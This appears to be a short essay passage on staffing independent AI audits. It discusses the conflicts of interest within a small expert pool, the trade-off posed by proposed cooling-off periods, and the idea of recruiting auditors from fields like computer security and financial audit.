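A small pool of experts causes a different kind of failure. If the same few dozen people build AI models, audit them and inspect the auditors, they are likely to overlook the same faults. They may also hesitate to criticise someone who could soon employ them. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would reduce this pressure but shrink the pool further. If 100 people are qualified and 20 a year would move between companies and auditors, a two-year wait would bar about 40 of them at any time from work they are qualified to do.

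Inspectors could instead recruit from neighbouring fields, such as computer security, accident investigation and financial audit. These recruits would need time to learn about AI and miss some faults that a specialist would catch. But they would bring different habits, and even a checker who misses half of all faults is useful if the specialists tend to miss different ones.
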